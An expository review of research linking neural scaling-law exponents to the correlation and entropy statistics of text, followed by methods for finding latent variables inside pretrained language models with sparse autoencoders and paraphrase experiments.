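We don't know the latent tree behind a natural text, or whether there is one, but we can count how often two tokens occur together at a given distance. In a random hierarchy model, these counts are enough to predict how much context a network can use. Cagnetta and Wyart conjectured that the same link holds for other data in which correlations between tokens decay with distance, so that a language model trained on $P$ examples to predict the next token "can only extract relevant information from an effective context window" whose size $t^*(P)$ depends on $P$.

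The conjecture doesn't mention a tree, so it could also be true of text without one. The word "only" is too strong for convolutional networks trained on a random hierarchy model, because these networks can reuse groupings learned near the target. Cagnetta and colleagues acknowledge this exception in their 2026 paper on natural language, but think it may not apply to real text.

### A first test on characters

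Cagnetta and Wyart tested the conjecture on lines from Shakespeare's plays and on English Wikipedia articles, treating each character as a token. They trained small transformers to predict the last character of a block from the $t$ characters before it.

In Shakespeare, the correlation between characters fell roughly as $t^{-\beta}$ with $\beta \approx 1.4$. By the earlier comparison with sampling noise, the usable context should then grow as

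$$t^*(P) \sim P^{1/(2\beta)} \approx P^{1/2.8}.$$

Doubling the usable context therefore takes $2^{2.8}$, or about 7, times as much text, compared with 64 times in the running example.

With a long window, the loss fell as a power of the training set size, $P^{-\alpha}$. With a shorter window, it followed the same curve for a while and then levelled off. If the conjecture is right, the levelling-off point should move in proportion to $t^{2.8}$, and the losses for all window lengths should fit one formula,

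$$\mathcal L(P,t) = t^{-\alpha z}\,F\!\left(\frac{P}{t^{z}}\right), \qquad z = 2\beta .$$

Here $F$ is a single curve that falls as a power law at first and then flattens. When Cagnetta and Wyart rescaled the axes this way, the curves for different windows lay on top of one another for both Shakespeare and Wikipedia.

The evidence is that the levelling-off moved at the rate given by the correlations. Levelling off alone would not be evidence, since any model stops improving once it has learned everything it can from a short window. Cagnetta and Wyart had measured the correlations without training a network, but they took the slope $\alpha$ from the learning curves, so this test couldn't explain its value.

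### Deriving the slope from two measurements

Cagnetta and colleagues derived the slope in the 2026 paper, for models that predict every token of a text. $P$ now counts training tokens. The derivation has three steps:

1. For each distance $t$, make a table of the correlations between all pairs of token values. Its largest singular value, which measures the strongest pattern in the table, falls as $t^{-\beta}$. Comparing it with the sampling noise gives the usable context, $t^*(P) \sim P^{1/(2\beta)}$, as before.
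2. Let $H_t$ be the conditional entropy of the next token, which is the lowest loss that any predictor can reach from the previous $t$ tokens. Suppose that it approaches its floor as a power of the context length, $H_t - H_\infty \sim t^{-\gamma}$.
3. Assume that the model quickly learns to make good use of all the tokens within its usable context. Its loss is then close to $H_{t^*(P)}$, and substituting step 1 into step 2 gives

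$$\mathcal L(P) - H_\infty \sim P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

In the running example, each level doubles the context and eventually cuts the excess loss to a quarter, so $\gamma = 2$. With $\beta = 3$, the formula gives an exponent of 1/3, which matches that of the slower law for the staircase.

The third step would fail if the error within the usable context fell only as $P^{-\delta}$, with $\delta$ smaller than $\gamma/(2\beta)$. The slope would then be set by $\delta$ instead. Cagnetta and colleagues expect this to happen with shallow networks, kernel methods and tables of string counts.

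### Predicted and measured exponents

They tested the formula on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Both had a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, mostly words and pieces of words.

Counting gives correlations directly but not conditional entropies, because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length. Cagnetta and colleagues therefore used the losses of trained models as upper bounds on the entropies. For short contexts, these bounds stopped falling once the training set was large enough. They also agreed across several kinds of model, including Mamba, which isn't a transformer, so they probably reflect the text more than the architecture.

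The main experiments used models built like GPT-2, with 98 million parameters for TinyStories and up to 600 million for WikiText. Further runs on TinyStories used the LLaMA design. For each training set size, Cagnetta and colleagues tuned the learning rate, the number of passes over the data and other settings, so that the amount of text would be the limiting factor. They then fitted a slope to the lowest losses reached with any context length, starting from the smallest training sets:

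| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation exponent $\beta$ | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| Entropy exponent $\gamma$ | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted slope $\gamma/(2\beta)$ | 0.185 ± 0.013 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |
| Measured slope, first 5 points | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Measured slope, first 8 points | 0.173 to 0.185 | 0.147 to 0.161 |
| Measured slope, first 12 points | 0.149 to 0.175 | – |

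Doubling the usable context should take about 3.4 times as much text for TinyStories and 3.7 times for WikiText. These factors are smaller than the 7 for Shakespeare, but the tokens in these two datasets are longer than the single characters used for Shakespeare.

The predictions agree with the measurements without any parameters fitted to the learning curves. The losses at different context lengths also fell on a single curve after rescaling with the measured $\beta$ and $\gamma$. To check the third step, Cagnetta and colleagues examined contexts of up to 12 tokens in one GPT-2-style model trained on TinyStories. For each context length, once the training set was well past the threshold, the remaining error fell faster than $P^{-0.185}$, as the derivation requires.

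The fit has several weak points. On TinyStories, the measured slope becomes shallower as larger training sets are included, and with all 12 points its range barely overlaps the predicted one. Correlations in WikiText follow one power law up to about 32 tokens and another beyond that, so its $\beta$ comes from six distances within the first range, and its $\gamma$ comes from only three context lengths. For the LLaMA-style model, the rescaled curves lined up best with $\beta$ at about 0.65, well below the measured 0.88. The formula gives a slope of 0.25 when $\beta$ is 0.65, but the model's actual slope was compatible with 0.185. Cagnetta and colleagues do not explain this discrepancy.

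The usable context in these experiments reached only a few tens of tokens, whereas current models have windows of 100,000 tokens or more. In a talk about the paper, *SNLP2026 中石 発表スライド(Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the Statistics of Natural Language)*, Nakaishi (2026) asks what happens when structures larger than a sentence begin to matter, and whether models still learn quickly within long contexts. Nakaishi also notes that the derivation does not explain its two main premises: that transformers learn structure soon after its correlations become detectable, and that the statistics of language follow power laws.

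### The missing floor

In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) warn that fitting such slopes with a straight line, without first subtracting the loss's floor, can make the exponent less than half its true size. A loss that approaches a floor above zero doesn't follow a straight line on logarithmic axes.

Cagnetta and colleagues fitted both the entropies and the learning curves without subtracting a floor. This doesn't invalidate their comparison, because if the loss at $P$ equals the entropy at $t^*(P)$, the local slopes of the two curves are related by the same factor of $2\beta$ with or without a floor. But 0.185 and 0.141 describe the curves only over the range tested, and shouldn't be used to extrapolate to much larger training sets.

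When Barkeshli and colleagues included a floor, they found an exponent of about 0.51 for two-layer transformers trained on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages. This exponent isn't directly comparable with the others because the text was different and the models made only one pass through it.

### Power laws without long-range correlations

Barkeshli and colleagues also trained transformers on data with no long-range structure. They drew a random graph with about 8,000 nodes and 50,000 links, and generated sequences by stepping from node to node at random. In these sequences, the next token depends only on the current one, correlations decay exponentially, and neither the nodes nor the links have power-law frequencies. The loss still fell as a power of the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. Since earlier tokens don't help predict the next one, all the improvement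 comes from better estimates of which nodes follow which. A power-law learning curve alone is therefore not evidence that a model uses more context as it gets more data.

A second experiment, closer to language, used sequences generated from a table of how often each token follows another in FineWeb-Edu. These sequences keep realistic token frequencies but lack any longer dependencies. The exponent was about 0.55, close to the 0.51 for real text, so long-range correlations seem to have little effect on the exponent in this setting.

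Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, attribute the slope to the training process. A language model converts its final outputs into probabilities with the softmax function. When one next token is much more probable than the rest, the gradients of the loss shrink as the model approaches the right answer. They argue that the excess loss then falls as the $-1/3$ power of training time, almost regardless of the data. In large training runs every step uses new text, so plotting the loss against the amount of text gives the same exponent. On this account, the number of steps limits such runs more than the amount of text does.

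Their formula fits published losses from three families of language models. Earlier fits to one of these, DeepMind's Chinchilla models, gave data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37, on either side of 1/3. But when Barkeshli and colleagues fitted each Chinchilla model size separately, the exponents ranged from about 0.3 to 0.6, so these data don't establish a universal value.

Cagnetta and colleagues' results are some evidence against a universal exponent when text is scarce. With the same number of points, the measured ranges for TinyStories and WikiText never overlap, although different floors could also cause this. Their models made many passes over the same text, with the number of passes tuned for each training set, so a lack of steps is unlikely to explain the loss. The two theories may describe different regimes, one in which text runs out and one in which training stops first. To tell the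 theories apart, one could train models on corpora with very different $\beta$ and $\gamma$, both in a single pass and in many, and fit a floor in every case. Only the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues predicts that the exponents will vary with the corpus.

*From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (Dębowski, 2025) gives a third account, starting from Zipf's law, by which the frequency of the $k$-th most common word falls as a power of $k$. Under further assumptions, this implies that new words keep appearing at a predictable rate, that conditional entropy falls as a power of context length, and finally that the loss can't fall faster than a certain power of the amount of text. The derivation uses $\gamma$, as does that of Cagnetta and colleagues, but not $\beta$.

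The two results are compatible because Dębowski's is an upper limit. A model trained on $P$ tokens can't predict better than an ideal reader who has all $P$ tokens as context, so the exponent can't exceed $\gamma$. If the entropy of TinyStories followed the same power law at every length, the limit would be 0.325, well above the measured slope.

Dębowski's main example, the Santa Fe process, has no hierarchy. Each token consists of a number, drawn independently from a Zipf distribution, and a random bit permanently attached to that number. A reader learns a new bit whenever a number appears for the first time. The conditional entropy falls as a power law in context length, as in language, even though shuffling the tokens would not change their statistics.

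### What the correlations imply about hierarchy

Researchers have often read power-law correlations as a sign of hierarchy. The argument comes from Lin and Tegmark's *Criticality in Formal Languages and Statistical Physics* (2016). In a probabilistic context-free grammar, the correlation between two symbols eventually falls exponentially with their distance in the tree. In a balanced tree, the number of tokens between them grows exponentially with that distance, so the correlation falls as a power law in the number of tokens. The power law in the running example arises in the same way. In a Markov chain, where the next token depends on a fixed number of previous ones, correlations instead fall exponentially with distance in the text.

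The argument shows that a hierarchy can produce power-law correlations, but not that such correlations imply a hierarchy. The correlations are also hard to measure reliably. *Do Neural Nets Learn Statistical Laws behind Natural Language?* (2017) reproduced Lin and Tegmark's curve for Wikipedia but doubted that their mutual-information method detects a true power law in ordinary prose.

Nakaishi, Yoshida and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Relationship between the Power Law and Hierarchical Structures*, checked the argument's assumptions on parse trees, the diagrams that linguists use to show how the words of a sentence combine into phrases. Their main source was about a million parsed sentences from the Wall Street Journal. They repeated the analysis on Wikipedia and on a Japanese corpus, with similar results:

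- The correlation between grammatical categories falls as a power of tree distance, not exponentially.
- The number of words between two nodes grows more slowly than tree distance itself, because English sentences branch mostly to the right and Japanese ones to the left.
- The expansions of two phrases depend on each other even when the phrases' categories are known, which a context-free grammar rules out.

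Sentence grammar therefore doesn't produce the power law in the way Lin and Tegmark proposed. The WikiText correlations in the 2026 results come from distances of up to 32 tokens, about the length of a sentence, so the success of the slope formula isn't evidence for a balanced tree at that scale. The formula itself is unaffected because it uses only $\beta$ and $\gamma$. Longer texts, with their paragraphs and sections, might fit the balanced-tree argument better. Nakaishi and colleagues point out that testing this would take many more texts with annotated discourse structure than now exist.

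Usable context doesn't need a tree to grow with training data either, because weaker dependencies take more data to detect, whatever produces them. *Incremental Learning of Sparse Attention Patterns in Transformers* (2026) uses a Markov chain in which the next token depends on several groups of earlier positions, some more strongly than others. *Attention Head Specialization* (2026) reports that, in an experiment with three such groups, transformers trained on larger datasets used more of the groups, starting with the most important.

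The fast learning within the usable context is the result closest to evidence of latent variables. A model that counted strings would need far more data for every additional token, so the GPT-2-style models must treat many different contexts as equivalent. But they could be grouping contexts by topic or word class, without anything like a tree. The synonym exchanges described earlier could test whether a model has built a latent variable for a phrase, but they require a list of interchangeable phrases. The grammar of a random hierarchy model provides one, but no such list exists for natural text.

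## Finding latent variables inside language models

To find latent variables in a pretrained language model, researchers have to guess which variables exist, then decide which layer, token and training checkpoint to examine. Six pieces of advice drawn from the theory can narrow this search. Natural text satisfies the theory's assumptions only loosely, so each piece of advice needs its own test on pretrained models.

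| Advice | Basis in the theory | Tests on pretrained language models |
|---|---|---|
| Look where a span ends | A left-to-right model first has all the evidence there | Indirect |
| Look for wider-span variables in later layers | Networks build each symbol from its children | Supported for the first half of the network |
| Look for wider-span variables in later checkpoints | Their correlations are weaker and take more data to detect | Indirect, in one model |
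| Don't expect variables whose correlation with the training target is below the sampling noise | Calculated thresholds | None for individual variables |
| Test a candidate by swapping equivalent expressions | Synonyms have the same effect on the rest of the sequence | Whole sentences only |
| Expect a code to persist after its span ends | The variable stays useful until its parent is known | Tested with stand-ins for the variables |

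### Persistence in five language models

As stand-ins for the unknown variables, Cagnetta and Acevedo used the features of sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network trained to rewrite each activation of a language model as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. It reconstructs the activation $\phi$ as

$$\hat\phi = b + \sum_i z_i\, w_i ,$$

where $w_i$ is the direction of feature $i$, $z_i$ is its strength and $b$ is a constant vector. Nearly all the strengths are zero for any one token. Researchers usually work out what a feature represents by reading the passages in which it is active.

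Cagnetta and Acevedo studied Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Pythia-160M, Llama-3-8B and Qwen3-8B, open models for which other groups had already published SAEs. The text came from WikiText and The Pile, a large mixed collection of English documents. They defined a feature's persistence as the average number of consecutive tokens for which it stays active, and summarised each layer by its 1,000 most frequently active features. They also summed each layer's autocorrelation over all lags to get its integrated autocorrelation.

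Both quantities grew with depth in all five models, although persistence levelled off or fell slightly in the last quarter of the layers. Across the layers of a single model, the correlation between the two ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, depending on the model, the text and the choice of mean or median persistence. This correlation is weak evidence by itself, because any two quantities that grow with depth are correlated across layers.

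Most features were also short-lived. In Gemma 2 2B, mean persistence grew from 1.1 tokens in the first layer to only 1.8. Few features last for tens of tokens, and these are the natural candidates for wide-span variables. Persistence is short partly because the SAEs set weak strengths to zero, which can switch a feature off for a single token. Ignoring these one-token gaps raised a layer's mean persistence by 10 to 44% but did not change the trend with depth.

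Features that are active more often also have longer runs by chance. A feature that is active on a random 5% of tokens has an average run of $1/(1-0.05)$, or about 1.05 tokens. To test whether frequency explained the growth of persistence with depth, Cagnetta and Acevedo shuffled the token positions within each sequence after computing the activations. This preserves how often each feature is active in a sequence but destroys the order. After shuffling, mean persistence in Gemma 2 2B stayed between 1.1 and 1.3 tokens at every depth, so most of the growth comes from the order of the activations.

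The shuffled activations still had a positive autocorrelation, which was the same at every lag and higher in deeper layers. It comes from the average activation of each sequence, which can reflect anything that stays the same throughout a passage, such as its subject. When Cagnetta and Acevedo subtracted this average from the original activations, the integrated autocorrelation rose only in the first half of the network, instead of throughout, and then roughly levelled off, with a mild decline in some cases. It also followed persistence more closely in most models, though not in Gemma 2 9B.

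So the advice to look in later layers for variables that cover longer spans of text applies only up to about the middle of the network. This may be partly because the last layers increasingly encode tokens the model has not yet read, as they did in the synthetic transformer described earlier.

### Removing persistent features

Cagnetta and Acevedo then removed features from the activations to see how much of the autocorrelation those features accounted for. In the deepest layer with an available SAE, they took the 400 most persistent features and chose 500 of their longest runs. For each run, they kept the last token as a reference and removed the feature's direction from the activations of all earlier tokens. As a control, they removed a feature that was active at the start of the run but did not persist.

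The table gives the percentage by which the average autocorrelation within the run fell. Ranges cover the two text collections.

| Model | One persistent feature | Three persistent features | All active features | Non-persistent control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.2–3.9 | 5.8–7.5 | 59–68 | under 0.1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.0–3.2 | 4.6–6.2 | 53 | under 0.1 |
| Pythia-160M | 12.2–13.3 | 18.0–24.3 | 44–60 | 0.7 |
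| Llama-3-8B | 4.2–4.4 | 4.4–5.6 | 64–68 | 0.1 or less |
| Qwen3-8B | 6.8–7.3 | 10.3–20.3 | 66–68 | 0.1–0.2 |

A few percent is a lot for one direction among thousands. But the direction of the effect follows almost from arithmetic. Removing a unit direction $w$ from an earlier activation $\phi_t$ changes its product with the reference activation $\phi_e$ by

$$-(\phi_t\cdot w)(\phi_e\cdot w),$$

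which is negative whenever both activations point the same way along $w$. A feature active at both tokens will usually meet this condition, while the control feature was inactive by the end of the run. The experiment's real contribution is therefore to measure how much of the autocorrelation a single feature carries.

The persistent features were also larger. In Gemma 2 9B on WikiText, a persistent feature typically accounted for 1.2% of an activation's squared length, compared with 0.29% for the control. This fourfold difference is too small to explain the gap between a 3% effect and one below 0.1%.

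Removing every active feature left about a third to a half of the autocorrelation. One reason is that the SAEs miss part of each activation. They still recovered more than 70% of the squared length in every layer, after Cagnetta and Acevedo excluded a few tokens with extremely large activations. The experiment measured only the autocorrelation, so it doesn't show whether the persistent features affect the models' predictions.

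### Dictionaries that look for slow features

An ordinary SAE processes every token separately. Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *Priors in Time*, argue that this makes it a poor tool for finding persistent variables. Its training loss is a sum of one term per token, which amounts to assuming that a feature's strength at one token is independent of its strength at the next. Yet in two pretrained models, the activations of the previous 500 tokens could explain up to 80% of the variance in the current token's activation.

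To test the effect of this assumption, they split the activations of Gemma 2 2B into slowly and rapidly changing parts with equal energy. On a scale from 0 to 1, the similarity of standard SAE features was 0.35 to 0.37 with the slow part and about 0.54 with the fast part. A search that uses only these features can therefore miss much of the slow signal, where wide-span variables should appear.

Lubana and colleagues proposed an alternative that uses attention to predict each activation from earlier ones, then applies an ordinary sparse dictionary to the part left unpredicted. The predictable part scored 0.75 against the slow signal. In 50 short stories written by GPT-5, it was much more similar for two tokens from the same event than for tokens from different events. It also grouped words correctly in sentences such as "The old man the boat", in which "man" is the verb. But many of its features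 are active at once, so it is better for locating spans than for identifying the variables behind them.

In *Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2025) instead reserve 20% of the dictionary for slow features. An additional training term pushes these features to be similar at adjacent tokens and different across unrelated passages. The second condition is necessary because a feature that never changed would satisfy the first perfectly. On exam questions, small probes predicted a question's subject, and which question a token came from, much better from these dictionaries than from standard ones. They predicted parts of speech as well or nearly as well. Reconstruction was about as good as with standard SAEs.

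Bhalla and colleagues also joined unrelated passages, such as a biology question and an article about *Animal Farm*. Many slow features switched on or off where the passages met, but some stayed active into the next one. The language model processes the joined passages as one text, so its activations may still encode the earlier passage, or the dictionary may be in error. By adding slow features to the activations during text generation, they could change the subject of the text while keeping it more coherent than with standard features. This is evidence that the language model uses the directions they found.

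Both methods decide in advance which part of the dictionary should be slow, so finding slow features there is partly a result of the design. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders*, let each feature learn its own timescale. Its state $h_j$ at token $t$ combines its previous state with its new activation $a_j$:

$$h_j^{(t)} = \lambda_j h_j^{(t-1)} + (1-\lambda_j)\,a_j^{(t)} .$$

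Without new activations, the state halves at every token if $\lambda_j = 0.5$ and about every 69 tokens if $\lambda_j = 0.99$. Training rewards only accurate reconstruction, so $\lambda_j$ becomes large only if remembering the feature helps to reconstruct later activations.

Most features became fast, but a small fraction were slow. Luo and colleagues tested probes on a text that switched between exam subjects. A probe that used only the slowest features predicted the current subject nearly as well as one whose features they had selected using the subject labels. A researcher could therefore find these features without knowing the subjects.

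Researchers often ask a language model to describe a feature from the passages where it is most active, then score how well the description predicts the feature's activity elsewhere. Choosing features by this score would miss many slow ones, which depend on long stretches of text, so descriptions based on individual tokens fit them less well. In Gemma 2 2B, the slowest 1% of features scored 0.79 and the fastest half 0.89. A low score alone is therefore not a good reason to discard a feature when searching for wide-span variables.

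### How fine should the dictionary be?

Researchers also have to choose how many features the dictionary contains. A small dictionary might have one feature for scientists, while a larger one might split it into separate features for Einstein and Turing. Both descriptions can be accurate, and reconstruction error alone doesn't show which corresponds to a variable the language model uses.

Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, propose using renormalisation for this problem. Renormalisation is a method from physics for describing a system at successively coarser resolutions while keeping the details that matter at each one. They distinguish the coarse-graining a network learns during training from the coarse-graining an analyst's tool imposes. They argue that a good tool should resolve features about as finely as the network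 does, or deliberately more coarsely. They also want bounds on how much the discarded details could affect the network's behaviour.

The proposal cites random hierarchy models as one formal model of data with structure at many scales. In these models, the right resolution is known. The running example has 256 token pairs but only 32 parent symbols, so a dictionary for a layer that has grouped the synonyms should need 32 features for that variable. If it has 256, it is either splitting a symbol or picking up traces of the original tokens. The proposal is so far a research agenda without experiments of its own, and this comparison would be an easy first test.

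### Span ends or whole spans?

Theory and synthetic experiments both indicate that a variable should first appear at the last token of its span. The evidence from pretrained models is less direct. Luo and colleagues sorted tokens by type and found that slow features became active disproportionately often at punctuation and conjunctions, and fast features at nouns. The punctuation result fits the theory because punctuation often ends a phrase, but a conjunction usually starts one. Token type is also only a rough substitute for marking where phrases end.

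Another result is a reason not to look only at the last token. In *A quantitative analysis of semantic information in deep representations*, Acevedo, Mascaretti and colleagues (2025) gave the language model DeepSeek-V3 sentences from novels in English and their translations into six other languages. For each English sentence, they found the other English sentence whose activations were most similar. They then checked how highly the second sentence's translation ranked in similarity to the first's. If a layer represents meaning independently of language, the second sentence's translation should rank near the top.

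The ranks were best in the central layers for all six languages. Averaging the activations of many tokens gave clearly better ranks than using a single token at the end, so information about a sentence's meaning is spread over many positions.

This doesn't contradict the theory, because a sentence of 40 to 80 tokens contains many phrases, each with its own end, and their codes should persist for a while afterwards. The experiment also left out the last two tokens of every sentence, usually punctuation, because they would have made all sentences look similar. It therefore provides little evidence about the boundary tokens. A sensible search would start at the ends of phrases and then check whether the code persists in the following tokens.

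### Swapping equivalent expressions

A translation is also a kind of synonym exchange, since it replaces the words but keeps the meaning. Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, made similar exchanges within English, using about 2,000 sentences of 6 to 10 words. They paired each sentence with a paraphrase, and with a sentence that had the same sequence of parts of speech but an unrelated meaning. For example, they paired "We must carefully observe the rules" with the paraphrase "The rules must be followed with care" and with the unrelated sentence "We can barely see the stars".

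They scored similarity by whether sentences had the same nearest neighbours as their partners, from 0 for unrelated sets to 1 for a perfect match. In DeepSeek-V3, paraphrases scored low in the early layers and high in the central ones. Pairs with the same grammatical pattern scored above 0.7 in every layer when the comparison kept the tokens in order. The early layers therefore respond to the wording and the central ones more to the meaning, as expected if the network builds more abstract variables with depth.

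The researchers then averaged the activations of each sentence's six translations to estimate the direction of its meaning. When they removed this direction, the sentence's correct paraphrase was among the three closest candidates 66% of the time, down from 85%. Removing an unrelated sentence's meaning direction instead lowered the figure only to 83%. A classifier that identified the grammatical pattern stayed at 85% accuracy in both cases.

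These results show that the central layers partly group sentences by meaning, but don't identify any particular latent variable. A paraphrase preserves the whole meaning of a sentence, whereas a synonym exchange in a random hierarchy model changes how a single symbol is expanded. The sentences were also short, and the researchers didn't intervene while the model was generating text.

A test for a single variable could use smaller exchanges. If a layer encodes the quantity in "She bought a dozen eggs", its activation at "eggs" should change much less when "a dozen" is replaced with "twelve", which keeps the quantity, than when it is replaced with "twenty". As with the synonym exchanges described earlier, the test needs both replacements. "Twelve" should still cause some change, because "a dozen" is less formal and sometimes means "roughly twelve", so the difference between the two changes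 matters more than whether the first is exactly zero.

### When in training to look

The earlier comparison with sampling noise implies that a variable whose correlation with the training target is ten times weaker should take about a hundred times as much text to learn. This gives researchers a rough way to rule out candidate variables before searching for them in a model. They can label the variable in a sample of text, measure how strongly it correlates with the tokens that follow, and compare the result with the noise expected for the model's training set.

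This is a guide rather than a strict rule. A network that reuses what it learns at one position can encode a variable at another, even where the variable's correlation with the target is too weak to detect. The comparison should therefore use the position where the correlation is strongest. The variable may also correlate more strongly with other latent variables than with any token, as the symbols of a random hierarchy model do. Some variables have no correlation with any single part of the target, and the parity experiments suggest that more data may not help with those.

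Researchers have tested the rule's consequences for language models' loss and usable context, but not for individual variables. A direct test would take several labelled variables with different correlation strengths and check the order in which they appear across training checkpoints.

The closest existing evidence comes from Pythia-6.9B, a larger relative of Pythia-160M with public checkpoints. In their study of paraphrases, Acevedo and colleagues measured how much of a sentence's activation lay along the average direction of sentences with the same grammatical pattern, and how much lay along its meaning direction. The grammatical share peaked very early in training, at up to about half of the activation's squared length. The meaning share grew later, mainly in the central layers.

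One would expect this order if grammar depends mostly on nearby words and meaning on wider context. But both measurements describe whole sentences, so they don't compare variables with narrow and wide spans. Grammatical patterns could also appear first simply because parts of speech are easy to infer from individual words.

### Objections

The most serious problem is that SAE features may not be the latent variables. A dictionary can split one variable into many features, or favour fast signals over slow ones, as Lubana and colleagues found. Cagnetta and Acevedo's main result partly avoids this problem because they calculated the autocorrelation from the activations, without a dictionary. Persistence also grew with depth in five models whose SAEs came from different groups and used different methods. This supports the general trend, but not the claim that any particular feature corresponds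 to a variable. One could test that claim by training SAEs on a transformer that has learned a random hierarchy model and comparing their features with the true symbols.

Text also has no marked span ends. Phrases vary in length and end at different places, so averaging over passages blurs any steps in the autocorrelation into a smooth decline. Researchers can use punctuation, parse trees or the event boundaries found by Lubana and colleagues as approximate span ends. They could then align passages at these boundaries before averaging, and check whether a feature appears at a boundary and disappears when the larger phrase ends.

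A feature may stay active throughout an article about whales because each new whale-related word triggers it again, not because the model has kept information about the topic. Shuffling rules out the explanation that deeper features simply occur more often, but it doesn't rule out repetition, because it also breaks up the clusters of related words within a passage. Luo and colleagues found that signals along SAE features faded faster in sequences of sentences taken from different documents than in normal documents, so part of the persistence depends on the continuity of the document. Repeated topic words would also produce this difference. A better test would measure the feature only at words such as "the" and "of", which provide almost no evidence about the topic. If the feature is still present in the activations there, the model must have carried the information forward from earlier words.

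The autocorrelation multiplies each coordinate only with itself, so it misses a variable that the model stores in different directions at different positions. A low autocorrelation is therefore not evidence that the model has dropped a variable. Cagnetta and Acevedo suggest correlating every coordinate at one position with every coordinate at the other. Comparing these correlations with the ordinary autocorrelation would show how much information models keep in fixed directions.
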